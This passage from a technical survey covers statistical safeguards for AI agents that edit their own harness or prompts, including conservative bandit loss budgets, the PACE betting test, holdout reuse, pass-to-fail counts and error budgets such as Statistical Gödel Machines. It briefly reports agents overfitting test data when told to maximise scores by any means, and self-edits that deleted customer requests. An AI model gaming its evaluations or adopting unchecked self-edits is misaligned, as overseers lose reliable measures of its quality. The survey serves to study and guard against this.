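where $L$ is a factor that grows only logarithmically with $n$. The first term is what ordinary UCB would lose anyway. The second comes from the rounds spent on the default. Each alternative can run up only a limited estimated shortfall before it either proves itself or drops out, and each default round pays back $\alpha\mu_0$ of that. Halving $\alpha$ therefore doubles the extra cost. If the default is already close to the best option, the extra cost is much smaller than the formula suggests, because a round on the default then loses very little.

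No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Wu and colleagues show that for any method that meets the constraint, some set of averages makes the regret at least of the order of $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ or $\sqrt{Kn}$, whichever is larger. This matches the upper bound except for the logarithmic factor. The bound holds even if the constraint applies only to the total after the last round, so in the worst case a company gains nothing by dropping the requirement for earlier rounds. On typical problems it may gain a lot. In their simulations, a method free to explore early had a clear advantage.

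A more obvious strategy is to play the default until the budget covers the most that UCB could lose over the whole period, then run UCB without any checks. This is safe, but it multiplies the main term of the regret by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ (about 14 for the refund agent), whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term. With 4 alternatives and 100,000 tasks, $\sqrt{Kn}$ is about 630, so the agent would first play the default for around 9,000 rounds. Conservative UCB's additive term, $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, is 57. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, which are not small, but the gap is large enough to remain when they are included. This strategy also requires knowing in advance how long the system will run.

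The results above assume that each option has a fixed average reward. In the *adversarial* setting, the rewards of the alternatives may follow any sequence, including one chosen to hurt the learner. Wu and colleagues use an algorithm designed for such rewards. It may act only if the reward so far would meet the requirement even after a round that earns nothing. The default must still have a fixed reward. The extra loss rises to the order of $KL^2/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, so the refund agent's factor of 14 becomes about 200. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the problem is inherently that much harder or a better algorithm could reduce this loss.

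### Why a permitted shortfall of zero leaves nothing to explore with

If $\alpha = 0$, a round on the default adds nothing to the budget, which starts at zero. Any trial of an unproven option could then push the budget below zero, so the learner can try only options already proven to be at least as good as the default.

We might instead allow a fixed total loss $B$ against the default, however long the system runs. This is nearly as restrictive. Detecting a difference of $\varepsilon$ between two options takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials, and if the alternative is worse by $\varepsilon$, those trials lose about $1/\varepsilon$ in total. With a limit of $B$, the learner therefore cannot look for improvements smaller than about $1/B$. Missing an improvement of that size for $n$ rounds forgoes a gain of about $n/B$. Over 10,000 rounds, the missed gain can be about 100 with a limit of 100,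 and about 1,000 with a limit of 10.

*The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) proves that, over $n$ rounds with $K$ options, any algorithm whose worst-case regret against one option is $B$ has worst-case regret at least of the order of $nK/B$ against some other option. If $B$ is constant, the learner can lose a fixed amount per round forever. A company that permits no loss at all effectively chooses not to experiment on its customers. A percentage budget works better because the permitted loss grows with the number of rounds.

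### Seeing what the other option would have earned

A learner can do better if it has *full information*, meaning that it sees the reward of every option in every round, rather than *bandit feedback*, which shows only the reward of the option it chose. An investor has full information because the returns of all shares are public, as Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) point out in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*. With full information, a learner can hold its expected loss against the baseline to a constant and still have nearly the best possible regret against all the other options.

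*Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) describes one way to do this. An ordinary learning algorithm runs alongside the baseline. This algorithm can fall behind the best option by at most $R$, which is about $\sqrt{n}$. At first the system follows the algorithm with probability $1/R$ and the baseline otherwise, so in expectation it loses at most 1 against the baseline. If the baseline falls $2R$ behind the best option, the algorithm must be at least $R$ ahead of the baseline, and the system has gained at least 1. The system then doubles the probability and restarts the algorithm. The second phase can lose at most 2, and it ends only after a gain of at least 2. Suppose three phases have ended, with gains of 1, 2 and 4. The fourth can lose at most 8, so the overall loss is at most 1, and this limit holds whenever the system stops.

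Lattimore's result shows that this fails for a fixed default under bandit feedback, because a learner that nearly always plays the default observes almost nothing about the other options. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is possible if the baseline plays every option some of the time, though regret rises as the baseline's least-played option becomes rarer. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) relaxes this condition for choices made up of parts, such as routes through a network. The baseline then only has to use each road as part of some route, and the loss against it grows logarithmically. Neither result helps with a refund agent whose control code always does the same thing.

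For an agent, a sandbox can supply full information. If both versions work on the same test tasks, we see the reward each would have received, and failures don't harm customers. This also makes paired tests of a single candidate possible. But the sandbox tasks have to resemble the real ones, which is again easier to arrange for programming than for conversations.

Users of a language model often indicate only which of two replies they prefer, rather than giving each a reward. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows that the usual budget test can then fail badly. Comparisons reveal differences between replies but not their overall level, so the lower bound on total reward may never become tight and the learner may stay on the baseline forever. Showing two copies of the baseline's reply doesn't help, since the user can only choose between them at random. The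 paper's algorithm pairs the baseline's reply with the plausible alternative it would learn the most from, and counts only the better of the two towards the guarantee. This is reasonable if the user reads both replies and uses one, but not if an agent carries out an action itself.

### Related options and rewards actually received

So far, trying one option has taught the learner nothing about the others. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) describe each option by $d$ numbers, called *features*, and assume that its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for all options, so the learner gains information about every option from each trial. The features can also describe the current customer, and the baseline may choose differently for different customers. Before each trial, the algorithm checks whether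 the running total would stay within the loss budget under the least favourable weights that still fit the data. The number of rounds in which it uses the baseline stays bounded however long the system runs, and depends on $d$ but not on the number of options, which may be infinite.

These guarantees concern expected reward, so an unlucky streak can still push the actual total below the minimum. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* gives an algorithm that prevents this with certainty. It adds up the reward received so far and tries something new only if the total would still be high enough after a round that earns nothing. The extra loss again doesn't grow with the number of rounds. But the default must earn a constant reward, as a bank deposit does, or at least one that always lies in a known range above zero. The refund agent's default doesn't qualify, because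 it fails three tasks in ten and could fail the first one.

### When a trial changes what comes next

In a bandit problem, a bad trial is over after one round, but in reinforcement learning, actions change the situation for later actions. Suppose a trial version of the refund agent promises a customer money that the shop's rules don't allow. Handing the conversation back to the default doesn't undo the promise, and the default may now fail a case that it would have solved from the start. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a step with the baseline may not rebuild the budget, because the system may be in a state that the baseline alone would never have reached.

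They also show that a condition on the rewards actually received is impossible to guarantee in this setting, because even the best policy can fall below the baseline through bad luck. They therefore compare expected rewards, given the sequence of policies that the system has run. Their algorithm, CUCRL2, keeps a set of environments that fit the data and finds the policy that would do best in the most favourable of them. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of the total reward from this policy and all the earlier ones. The estimate has to cover many steps, since the new policy runs for a while before the next check. If the total might fall short, the algorithm runs the baseline instead.

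The number of steps spent following the baseline can grow as $\sqrt{n}$, whereas in a bandit problem it grows at most logarithmically. In a simulated stock-keeping problem with 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained version often did in the first 15,000 steps, particularly when $\alpha$ was small.

The proof assumes that under every policy the agent eventually gets from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. That is a strong assumption for an agent that can delete files. The problem is much easier if the work comes in separate episodes of fixed length that all start from the same state. Each episode is then like one round of a bandit problem, and the number of episodes that use the baseline is again logarithmic.

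### When nobody knows the baseline's reward exactly

A company usually has a good estimate of its default's performance but doesn't know the exact figure. Wu and colleagues therefore give the default a confidence interval too, and use its upper end to calculate the minimum total reward the learner must reach. The regret bound hardly changes, with one constant rising from 6 to 7.

With limited data, however, this can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose an alternative is an exact copy of the default, and we know only that both solve between 60% and 80% of their tasks. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a test that bounds the two separately rejects the copy, because the copy's lower bound of 0.6 is less than 90% of the default's upper bound of 0.8, which is 0.72. But the two have the same true rate, so the copy exceeds 90% of the default's rate by at least 0.06. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates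 for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) avoids this double counting by putting a single bound on the difference between the alternative's performance and the required fraction of the default's. Petrik and colleagues' method uses the same idea when it compares both policies in the same possible environment.

Cheng's second change is *recertification*. An early trial is recorded at a very pessimistic value because little was known at the time. Recertification recalculates the total for the whole history using current knowledge, then keeps the old or new total, whichever is higher.

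Cheng tested both changes in a simulated linear model with five features, 32 alternatives per round, and $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05. Each run began with 20 past observations and then lasted 200 rounds. The figures show how often the learner fell back on the baseline, averaged over 256 runs:

| Budget test | Past data on varied options | Past data on the baseline only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 88.2% | 94.1% |
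| One bound on the difference | 19.4% | 91.8% |
| One bound, with recertification | 0.5% | 12.1% |

With varied past data, reward rose from 0.8% above the baseline to 5.6% with the single bound and 6.1% with recertification, about the same as without any constraint. The second column probably better represents a company that has only ever run one version. There, the single bound barely raised reward by itself, and most of the improvement came from recertification. None of the conservative methods broke the constraint in any run. Cheng's proof also covers alternatives that some process generates along the way, which sounds promising for self-editing agents, but it requires a reward that is linear in known features, doesn't drift, and has a known limit on its noise.

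### Candidate edits as options

An agent that rewrites its own harness could treat each candidate edit as an option and each customer's task as a round. It needs the same bookkeeping: a record of how each version has performed, a lower bound on total performance, and a rule that sends the next task to the baseline when the budget is too low. The same budget could also limit how much an adopted change may lose before a rollback.

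One obstacle is the number of edits. In the theory $K$ is fixed, but an agent can write a new candidate every night, and each one starts without a record. Many edits also make no real difference. By the same calculation as in the table for the 80% alternative, an edit that solves 70% of its tasks, the same as the baseline, would need about 570 default rounds before its own results kept it within the loss budget. Ten such edits would take up several thousand tasks and bring no improvement. The linear methods avoid the dependence on $K$, but they need features of an edit whose weighted sum gives its success rate, and no such features are known for changes to a prompt. In practice, an agent would probably have to screen its edits in a sandbox first and use the loss budget only for the few that pass.

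The budget also depends on how bad a single failure can be. We assumed that a failed task has a reward of 0. If a wrong payment does as much damage as fifty solved tasks do good, its reward is −50. A trial that might end that way can use up 50.63 of the budget, which takes about 720 default rounds to accumulate. The guarantee also covers only the total reward, so it does not protect the individual customer whose refund goes wrong.

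Edits that write to memory are harder still. If a trial version stores a wrong rule about refunds and the baseline reads the same memory, the baseline's later results get worse too. The budget then credits each default round with 0.07 that the default no longer earns. This is the reinforcement-learning case again, but without the assumption that every state is recoverable. Giving each version its own copy of the memory and resetting it after every task makes the problem close to a bandit problem again, but the agent can't carry anything over from one customer to the next. Resetting the memory also doesn't undo the emails the agent has sent or the refunds it has paid.

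## Testing a proposed change before adopting it

An agent that screens its edits in a sandbox usually runs each edited version on a small set of tasks and adopts it if it scores higher than the current version. ZayxShawn calls this rule *greedy acceptance*.

Some systems don't check whether a change raises the score. The framework in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) adopts any new version that runs. One model added a step that shortened long histories, and on a set of banking tasks this step deleted the customers' requests. Other systems require more than a higher score. *Self-Harness* (2026) uses two task sets. According to Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, it adopts a change only if the average score rises on at least one set and falls on neither.

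Even a crude test is probably better than none. According to *Harness-R1* (2026), strong language models that edit a harness without rerunning the agent make changes that look reasonable but sometimes lower the agent's reward. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 revised its own harness several times without any test results, and its success rate on 89 command-line tasks fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. That is a drop of only about five tasks, averaged over two runs, so part of it may be chance.

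### Lucky scores

A higher score is weak evidence that a change helped, because an agent's results vary even when nothing about it changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran unchanged agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature to 0, which should make its output repeatable, did not remove the variation.

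Self-improving agents often have far fewer tasks to test on. Suppose an edit is worthless but changes the outcome on 8 of 40 tasks, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The edited version scores higher than the current one if at least five of the eight changes are gains, which happens 36% of the time. An agent that tries 50 such edits one by one and adopts each one that scores higher will adopt about 18 of them. If it tests eight edits at a time and their results are independent, at least one edit will beat the current version in 97% of rounds.

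This is the problem of multiple testing. A researcher who tests many hypotheses and reports whatever looks significant will report many false findings, and greedy acceptance similarly accepts many edits that only appear to help. A larger test set makes seriously harmful edits easier to catch, but a worthless edit still comes out ahead almost half the time, though by a smaller margin.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, saw this in an experiment where a language model proposed changes to a classification program for 200 rounds. In each round, the system compared up to eight candidates with the current program and adopted the best one if it scored higher. Over 30 runs, the system made 75 false acceptances with 2,000 test examples (roughly one in five of all acceptances) and 71 with 10,000 (roughly one in six).

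### Reusing the same test set

Multiple testing would be a problem even if every edit were tested on new tasks. Reusing tasks adds a second problem, because each result influences which edit comes next, so the edits adapt to those particular tasks. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began the formal study of this effect, and ZayxShawn's diagnosis of greedy acceptance builds on this line of research.

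In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, published a year later, the same researchers (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with random data. They gave each record 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They used half the records for training and kept the other half as a *holdout*, data set aside to check the result. A simulated analyst selected numbers that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout. Each of the 500 numbers matched the holdout labels slightly better than chance, by luck, so combining them raised the score further. An agent that collects edits because they helped on the same 40 tasks may also be accumulating lucky results.

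Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the holdout. If a result on the training data roughly agrees with the holdout, the analyst learns only that it agrees. Otherwise, the analyst receives the holdout result with random noise added. They also show that short answers are safer. If all earlier answers fit into $k$ bits, they can lead to at most $2^k$ different next tests, so the error probability grows by at most a factor of $2^k$. That limit is 1,024 for ten yes-or-no answers, but about a trillion for a single list of which of 40 tasks passed.

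In practice, reuse often does less harm than this worst case allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, told research agents only whether each new model beat the best one so far. The agents did about as well as they did when given full scores. For 50 attempts and 5,000 test examples, the guaranteed margin of error on measured accuracy is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh. With 40 examples, those margins grow to 27 and 53 points, so the guarantee is of little help to an agent with a small test set. Reuse also did harm when agents had direct access to the test data and instructions to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result on those data was more than 10% better than on held-out data.

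### Testing by betting

PACE, ZayxShawn's acceptance test, sets a stricter requirement than an increase in score. It tracks the evidence for the candidate as a running number $E$, which starts at 1.

1. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same task.
2. If both succeed or both fail, discard the result as a tie. Otherwise the task is decisive. Set $w = 1$ if the candidate solved it and $w = 0$ if the incumbent did.
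3. Replace $E$ by $E \times (1 + \lambda(2w - 1))$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
4. If $E$ has reached $1/\delta$, adopt the candidate. If not, go on to the next task, and reject the candidate if the tasks run out.

We can think of $E$ as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and, before each decisive task, bets a fraction $\lambda$ of their current wealth at even odds that the candidate will win. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each decisive task with probability at most one half. The bet is then fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1.

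This limits how often the gambler can get rich by luck. Let $\delta = 0.05$, so that the threshold is 20, and let $q$ be the probability that a candidate that is no better ever reaches it. A gambler who stops on reaching 20 has an expected wealth of at least $20q$. As this cannot exceed 1, $q$ is at most 1/20. In general,

$$\Pr(E \text{ ever reaches } 1/\delta) \le \delta.$$

This is Ville's inequality. It covers every moment of the test at once, so PACE is anytime-valid, meaning that it can check the evidence after each task and stop as soon as there is enough. An ordinary 5% test does not allow this, because each extra check gives a worthless candidate another chance to pass.

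### What it takes to pass

ZayxShawn uses $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Each win multiplies the evidence by 1.5 and each loss halves it. Seven straight wins raise the evidence to 17.1, which is not enough, but eight raise it to 25.6, which is. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins, because nine raise the evidence to only 19.2.

A loss costs more than a win gains, so a candidate has to win well over half of the decisive tasks for its evidence to grow. The break-even point is

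$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.5 + \ln 2} \approx 63\%.$$

| Share of decisive tasks won | Typical change in evidence per decisive task | Decisive tasks typically needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | × 1.50 | 8 |
| 90% | × 1.34 | 10 |
| 75% | × 1.14 | 23 |
| 65% | × 1.02 | 143 |
| 60% | × 0.97 | usually rejected |

In the earlier example of 74 solved tasks against 70, the new version won 10 of 16 decisive tasks, or 62.5%, which is just below the break-even point. The evidence after all 16 is 0.9, slightly less than at the start. Even if the four-point gain is real, PACE will usually reject this version no matter how many tasks we add, though it could pass if its wins came early.

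A smaller stake of $\lambda = 0.2$ would lower the break-even point to 55%, and the new version would typically pass after about 100 decisive tasks, or 620 tasks in total. But a candidate that wins every decisive task would need 17 wins instead of 8. The best stake depends on the size of the improvement, which nobody knows in advance.

The minimum of eight decisive tasks matters most for small test sets. If two versions differ on 16% of tasks, as in the example, 40 tasks contain only about six decisive ones, too few for any candidate to pass. The minimum is this high partly because the test lets us stop at any time. If we had decided beforehand to stop at exactly five decisive tasks, five wins would be enough to pass an ordinary 5% test, since a fair coin comes up heads five times in a row only about 3% of the time.

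### How PACE performed

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, mostly on school mathematics problems. Another language model proposed one edit to the prompt per round. The acceptance rule used the same 40 tasks in every round, and ZayxShawn audited its decisions on 120 other tasks. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy on the audit tasks did not rise.

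In the first setting, the prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was known to be a large improvement. The second setting had no such improvement to find, and the models answered with some randomness, as deployed agents usually do. The figures are averages over five runs in the first setting and three in the second.

| Setting | Model size | Rule | Edits adopted per run | False acceptances | Change in accuracy (points) |
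|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known improvement | 1.5B | greedy | 3.4 | 42% | +57 |
| | | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +57 |
| | 3B | greedy | 3.0 | 30% | +54 |
| | | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 |
| No known improvement | 0.5B | greedy | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 |
| | | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
| | 1.5B | greedy | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 |
| | | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | −1 |
| | 3B | greedy | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |
| | | PACE | 0 | none adopted | 0 |

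The clearest difference is that greedy acceptance kept rewriting the prompt where there was nothing to gain, while PACE left it almost unchanged. It is less certain that greedy acceptance reduced accuracy. The weakest model lost 4.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.0 between runs. The middle model lost 3.1 points, but its standard deviation was 7.0, so the loss may be chance. The two largest PACE percentages in the table mean little because they are based on about one acceptance in three runs.

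In the first setting, no false acceptances among five is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, so support for the 5% limit comes mainly from the proof, not these runs. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did just as well there. By stopping early, PACE used about 18% fewer task runs than greedy acceptance.

The small test set probably explains why PACE gained only 14 of a possible 18 points when the harmful instruction was milder. On 40 tasks, an 18-point improvement produces about seven more wins than losses on average, and PACE needs at least eight wins to adopt an edit. It either adopts an edit or rejects it, so the average of 14 probably includes runs that missed the improvement altogether.

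These models are all from one family and small by current standards, and only their prompts changed. The test needs only paired results, so it could also apply to edits to code, tools or skills. ZayxShawn argues this but does not test it.

### When the search has already used the test tasks

PACE's guarantee applies to one candidate at a time. If an agent tests 100 worthless edits at $\delta = 0.05$, it can expect up to five false acceptances. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) instead sets a fixed error budget for the whole run. Such corrections make real improvements harder to detect. In ZayxShawn's experiments, one method that adjusts for repeated testing missed even the large improvement when $\delta$ was 0.01.

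The guarantee also assumes that the search for the candidate didn't use the test tasks. Suppose the refund agent fails two test tasks about parcels lost abroad, and the model that proposes edits reads the transcripts and adds a rule that fits exactly those two cases. The candidate will win both tasks even if the rule makes it worse on other parcels, so the gambler is no longer making a fair bet. ZayxShawn's experiments reuse 40 tasks in every round, so the theorem doesn't fully cover them, and the paper treats the effect of reuse as an empirical matter.

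Sun and colleagues applied a paired test at the 5% level to each candidate change, using a fixed number of examples instead of bets. In 30 runs on a reused set of 2,000 examples, the test made four false acceptances out of about 190, compared with 75 under the greedy rule. However, the model that proposed the changes got its detailed feedback from a separate development set. An agent that can read its individual test results has more opportunity to fit them.

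The same experiment suggests that false acceptances may do little harm. With 2,000 examples, the greedy rule improved true accuracy by 7.0 points and the paired test by 6.5. With 10,000 examples, both gained 7.2. Most of the falsely accepted changes were presumably close to neutral, and the greedy rule also accepted small improvements that the stricter test rejected. These results are less reassuring for an agent whose edits can do serious damage, such as one that handles payments.

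A simple precaution is to use separate sets of tasks for the search and the acceptance test, and to return only "accepted" or "rejected" from the test. Even these results reveal a little about the test set, but much less than scores or transcripts would.

### Counting newly broken tasks

PACE tests whether a candidate wins more tasks than it loses, so it can adopt one that breaks some tasks. With 30 wins and 10 losses, the evidence reaches 187 and the candidate passes easily, even though it fails ten tasks the incumbent solved. These losses don't show up in an average score, which would be the same for 20 wins and no losses.

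Self-improving agents are especially prone to such losses because they usually learn from failures. The model that writes the edit is shown what went wrong, and little prompts it to consider what already works. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) notes that fixing one group of tasks can make another worse, which may stop step-by-step improvement.

Software developers deal with this by rerunning old tests before every release. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same practice to agents. The system runs the current agent on a development set and records each step. Automatic checks decide whether a task passed, and where there are none, a language model judges the record without seeing the agent's prompt or code. Scripts then count the most common kinds of failure, and the system writes one candidate and states which failures it should fix. It runs the candidate on the same tasks and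 counts how many were repaired (*fail-to-pass*) and how many were broken (*pass-to-fail*). It adopts the candidate if the repairs mostly match the stated aim and few tasks break. *AgentDevel* sets no fixed limit on broken tasks, so each developer has to choose one.

Five of the eleven candidates on StableToolBench, a benchmark for using software tools, show how this works:

| Candidate | Tasks repaired | Tasks broken | Share of passing tasks broken | Decision |
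|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | 0.6% | adopted |
| 3 | 42 | 28 | 4.0% | rejected |
| 7 | 9 | 15 | 2.1% | rejected |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | 0.3% | adopted |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.3% | adopted |

Candidate 3 repaired more tasks than any other and would have raised the total by 14, so greedy acceptance would have kept it. AgentDevel rejected it because it broke 28 tasks. The last two adoptions show a weakness of counting without a statistical test. If repairs and breakages were equally likely, a candidate would do at least as well as candidate 9 about 14% of the time, and at least as well as candidate 10 about 23% of the time. PACE could not have accepted either, since both have fewer than eight wins.

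Across four benchmarks, Zhang's agents improved considerably without a change of model. For example, success on web tasks rose from 17% to 35.5%, and the share of software problems solved on SWE-bench Verified rose from 15% to 30%. To isolate the effect of the pass-to-fail rule, Zhang also ran the system on the web tasks without it:

| | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks repaired | 214 | 230 |
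| Tasks broken | 18 | 95 |
| Releases that broke too many tasks | 0 | 4 |
| Final score on unseen tasks | 34.2% | 35.0% |

The rule prevented most of the breakage with little downside, but it did not raise the final score. The zero in the third row is also less impressive than it looks, because the rule is designed to reject such releases. The agent developed with the rule passed 78.5% of its development tasks, more than twice its score on unseen ones. The two sets may use different measures, but a gap this large suggests the agent had adapted to its development tasks. If so, the count of broken tasks may also understate the breakage on new tasks.

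A pass-to-fail count also includes tasks that fail by bad luck. One of the agents in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% in all five attempts. Running such an agent twice without changing it would produce many pass-to-fail results. A 1% limit on broken tasks would then reject almost every proposed change, unless each version runs several times on every task.

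Wang and colleagues, whose study of skill documents showed how many solved tasks greedy acceptance can break, combine a statistical test with a limit on breakage. Their rule adopts an edit only if its wins outweigh its losses, the difference is unlikely to be luck, and the share of solved tasks it breaks stays below a set limit. Losses can optionally be given more weight than wins. In tests on five benchmarks and four models, the rule reduced breakage compared with greedy acceptance in 19 of the 20 combinations and made no difference in the other. The final score was higher in all 20, by an average of 8.7 points. Unlike in Zhang's experiment, preventing breakage also improved overall performance, perhaps because each edit builds on earlier ones and a harmful edit stays in the document. But Wang and colleagues also reuse their validation tasks at every step, so their limit on false acceptances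 applies only to a single comparison, not the whole series.

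## Keeping a long series of changes from adding up to a decline

An acceptance test with $\delta = 0.05$ limits the error for each candidate but not for a long series of them. If 100 worthless candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, and the results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99%.

How much this matters depends on what the agent accepts by mistake. False acceptances did little harm in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, but there were still real improvements to find. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) tested a case where few remained. A small language model started with a prompt that already let it solve 78% of a set of mathematics problems. Over 100 rounds, the model proposed edits to the prompt, and the system adopted any edit that scored higher on fresh tasks. In 7 of 10 runs, accuracy on separate test tasks fell at some point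 more than two points below an earlier level, and 54 of the 120 accepted edits brought no gain. When the system required a lead of at least one standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the measured difference), no run had such a fall, and the final gain was about the same.

Losses can also add up without any statistical error. Many approval rules tolerate a small loss, because a change may be worth having for other reasons, such as lower cost. Suppose the refund agent solves 70% of its tasks, and the rule approves any candidate that is at most one percentage point worse than the incumbent. The rule would approve twenty candidates in a row, each one point worse than the last. The twentieth would solve 50% of tasks, 20 percentage points below the baseline.

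### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. A *non-inferiority trial* aims to show that a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If every trial compares the new drug with the latest approved one, quality can fall a little each time. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same risk in diagnostic software that keeps learning from new patients. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update such software under a protocol agreed in advance, but had not specified what the protocol should require.

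In the simulations, a program had two measures of quality: sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable compared with an earlier version if neither measure fell by more than five points and at least one rose. The policies differed mainly in which earlier versions they used for this comparison.

In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the incumbent on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. Every such step is acceptable, but after two of them both measures are 1.25 points lower. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the sensitivity of the last approved version, averaged over 50 runs:

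| Policy | Compares the update with | Gradual decline | Alternating decline and improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | never updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Reset | the incumbent | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update only with the incumbent allowed bio-creep. Comparing only with the first version prevented it, but software that had improved then lost much of its gain, because an update could be much worse than the incumbent and still match the weak first version. Only BAC did well in both cases.

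BAC stands for "bad approval count", the number of approved updates that are unacceptable compared with at least one earlier approved version. The policy keeps the expected count in any window of 15 rounds at or below 0.2. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. The policy compares each update with the oldest version first and rejects it at the first failure. Comparing an update with many versions needs no extra correction, because a bad update can be approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is already limited.

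The protection slows down good updates, so a manufacturer whose updates are nearly all good loses a lot of sensitivity by using it. When every proposal was four points better than the incumbent, average sensitivity over the 20 rounds was 75.3% under BAC, 77.1% under Reset and 79.0% if every update was adopted. When the manufacturer retrained the program on increasing amounts of data, sensitivity averaged 82.5% under BAC and 92.2% if every update was adopted.

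BAC also failed when the ranking of versions kept changing. It approved updates that looked better only at certain moments, and its last version had a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original program. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such methods control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

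### One error budget for the whole run

A window of 15 rounds limits errors only within that window. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead limit the chance of even one false acceptance in the entire life of the system. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. Their version replaces the proof with a statistical test:

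1. The agent searches for a candidate on development tasks, which it may inspect freely.
2. The system fixes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. Before any results come in, the system reserves an error share for this test. The $k$-th test gets $\delta_k = \delta/[k(k+1)]$.
4. Both versions run on fresh confirmation tasks, and the candidate replaces the incumbent only if it passes at level $\delta_k$.
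5. The system records the share as spent, even if the candidate failed or the test broke off.

The test can be a betting test like PACE's or an ordinary test with a fixed number of tasks. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first three shares are 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow. Since $1/[k(k+1)]$ equals $1/k - 1/(k+1)$, the intermediate terms cancel and the first $n$ shares add up to $\delta[1 - 1/(n+1)]$.

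The proof uses the *union bound*, which states that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances:

$$\Pr(\text{any false acceptance}) \;\le\; \sum_{k \ge 1} \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} \;=\; \delta.$$

Each test must keep to its own limit whatever happened before, so the confirmation tasks must be fresh. The tests do not also have to be independent.

As a corollary, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every adopted change is a true improvement, so the incumbent never declines or falls below the baseline. The measure of quality and the mix of tasks must stay the same throughout, and the agent must not alter the test. The system must also change only by adopting candidates, so an agent that adds to its memory between tests doesn't qualify. The corollary also fails if the adoption rule tolerates small losses, because these can add up even if every test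 result is correct.

### What the stricter rule gave up

Wu, Yin and colleagues first tried the method on a small numerical problem, choosing how finely to divide an interval when approximating 36 integrals. Each run had 40 rounds. A rule that adopted whatever scored higher on eight tasks made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the error budget, no run made a false acceptance and the final success rate was slightly higher (77.7% versus 75.8%), but this took about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% limit on each test also produced no false acceptances and reached the same 77.7% success rate, with fewer evaluations than the error budget needed.

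In a second set of simulations, the candidates included strong and weak improvements, changes with no effect, and harmful changes. Quality started at 0 and rose or fell by the true effect of each adopted change.

| Size of a strong improvement | Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Improvements adopted per run | Final quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 5.4 | 1.30 |
| | shared budget | 0.15% | 5.0 | 1.25 |
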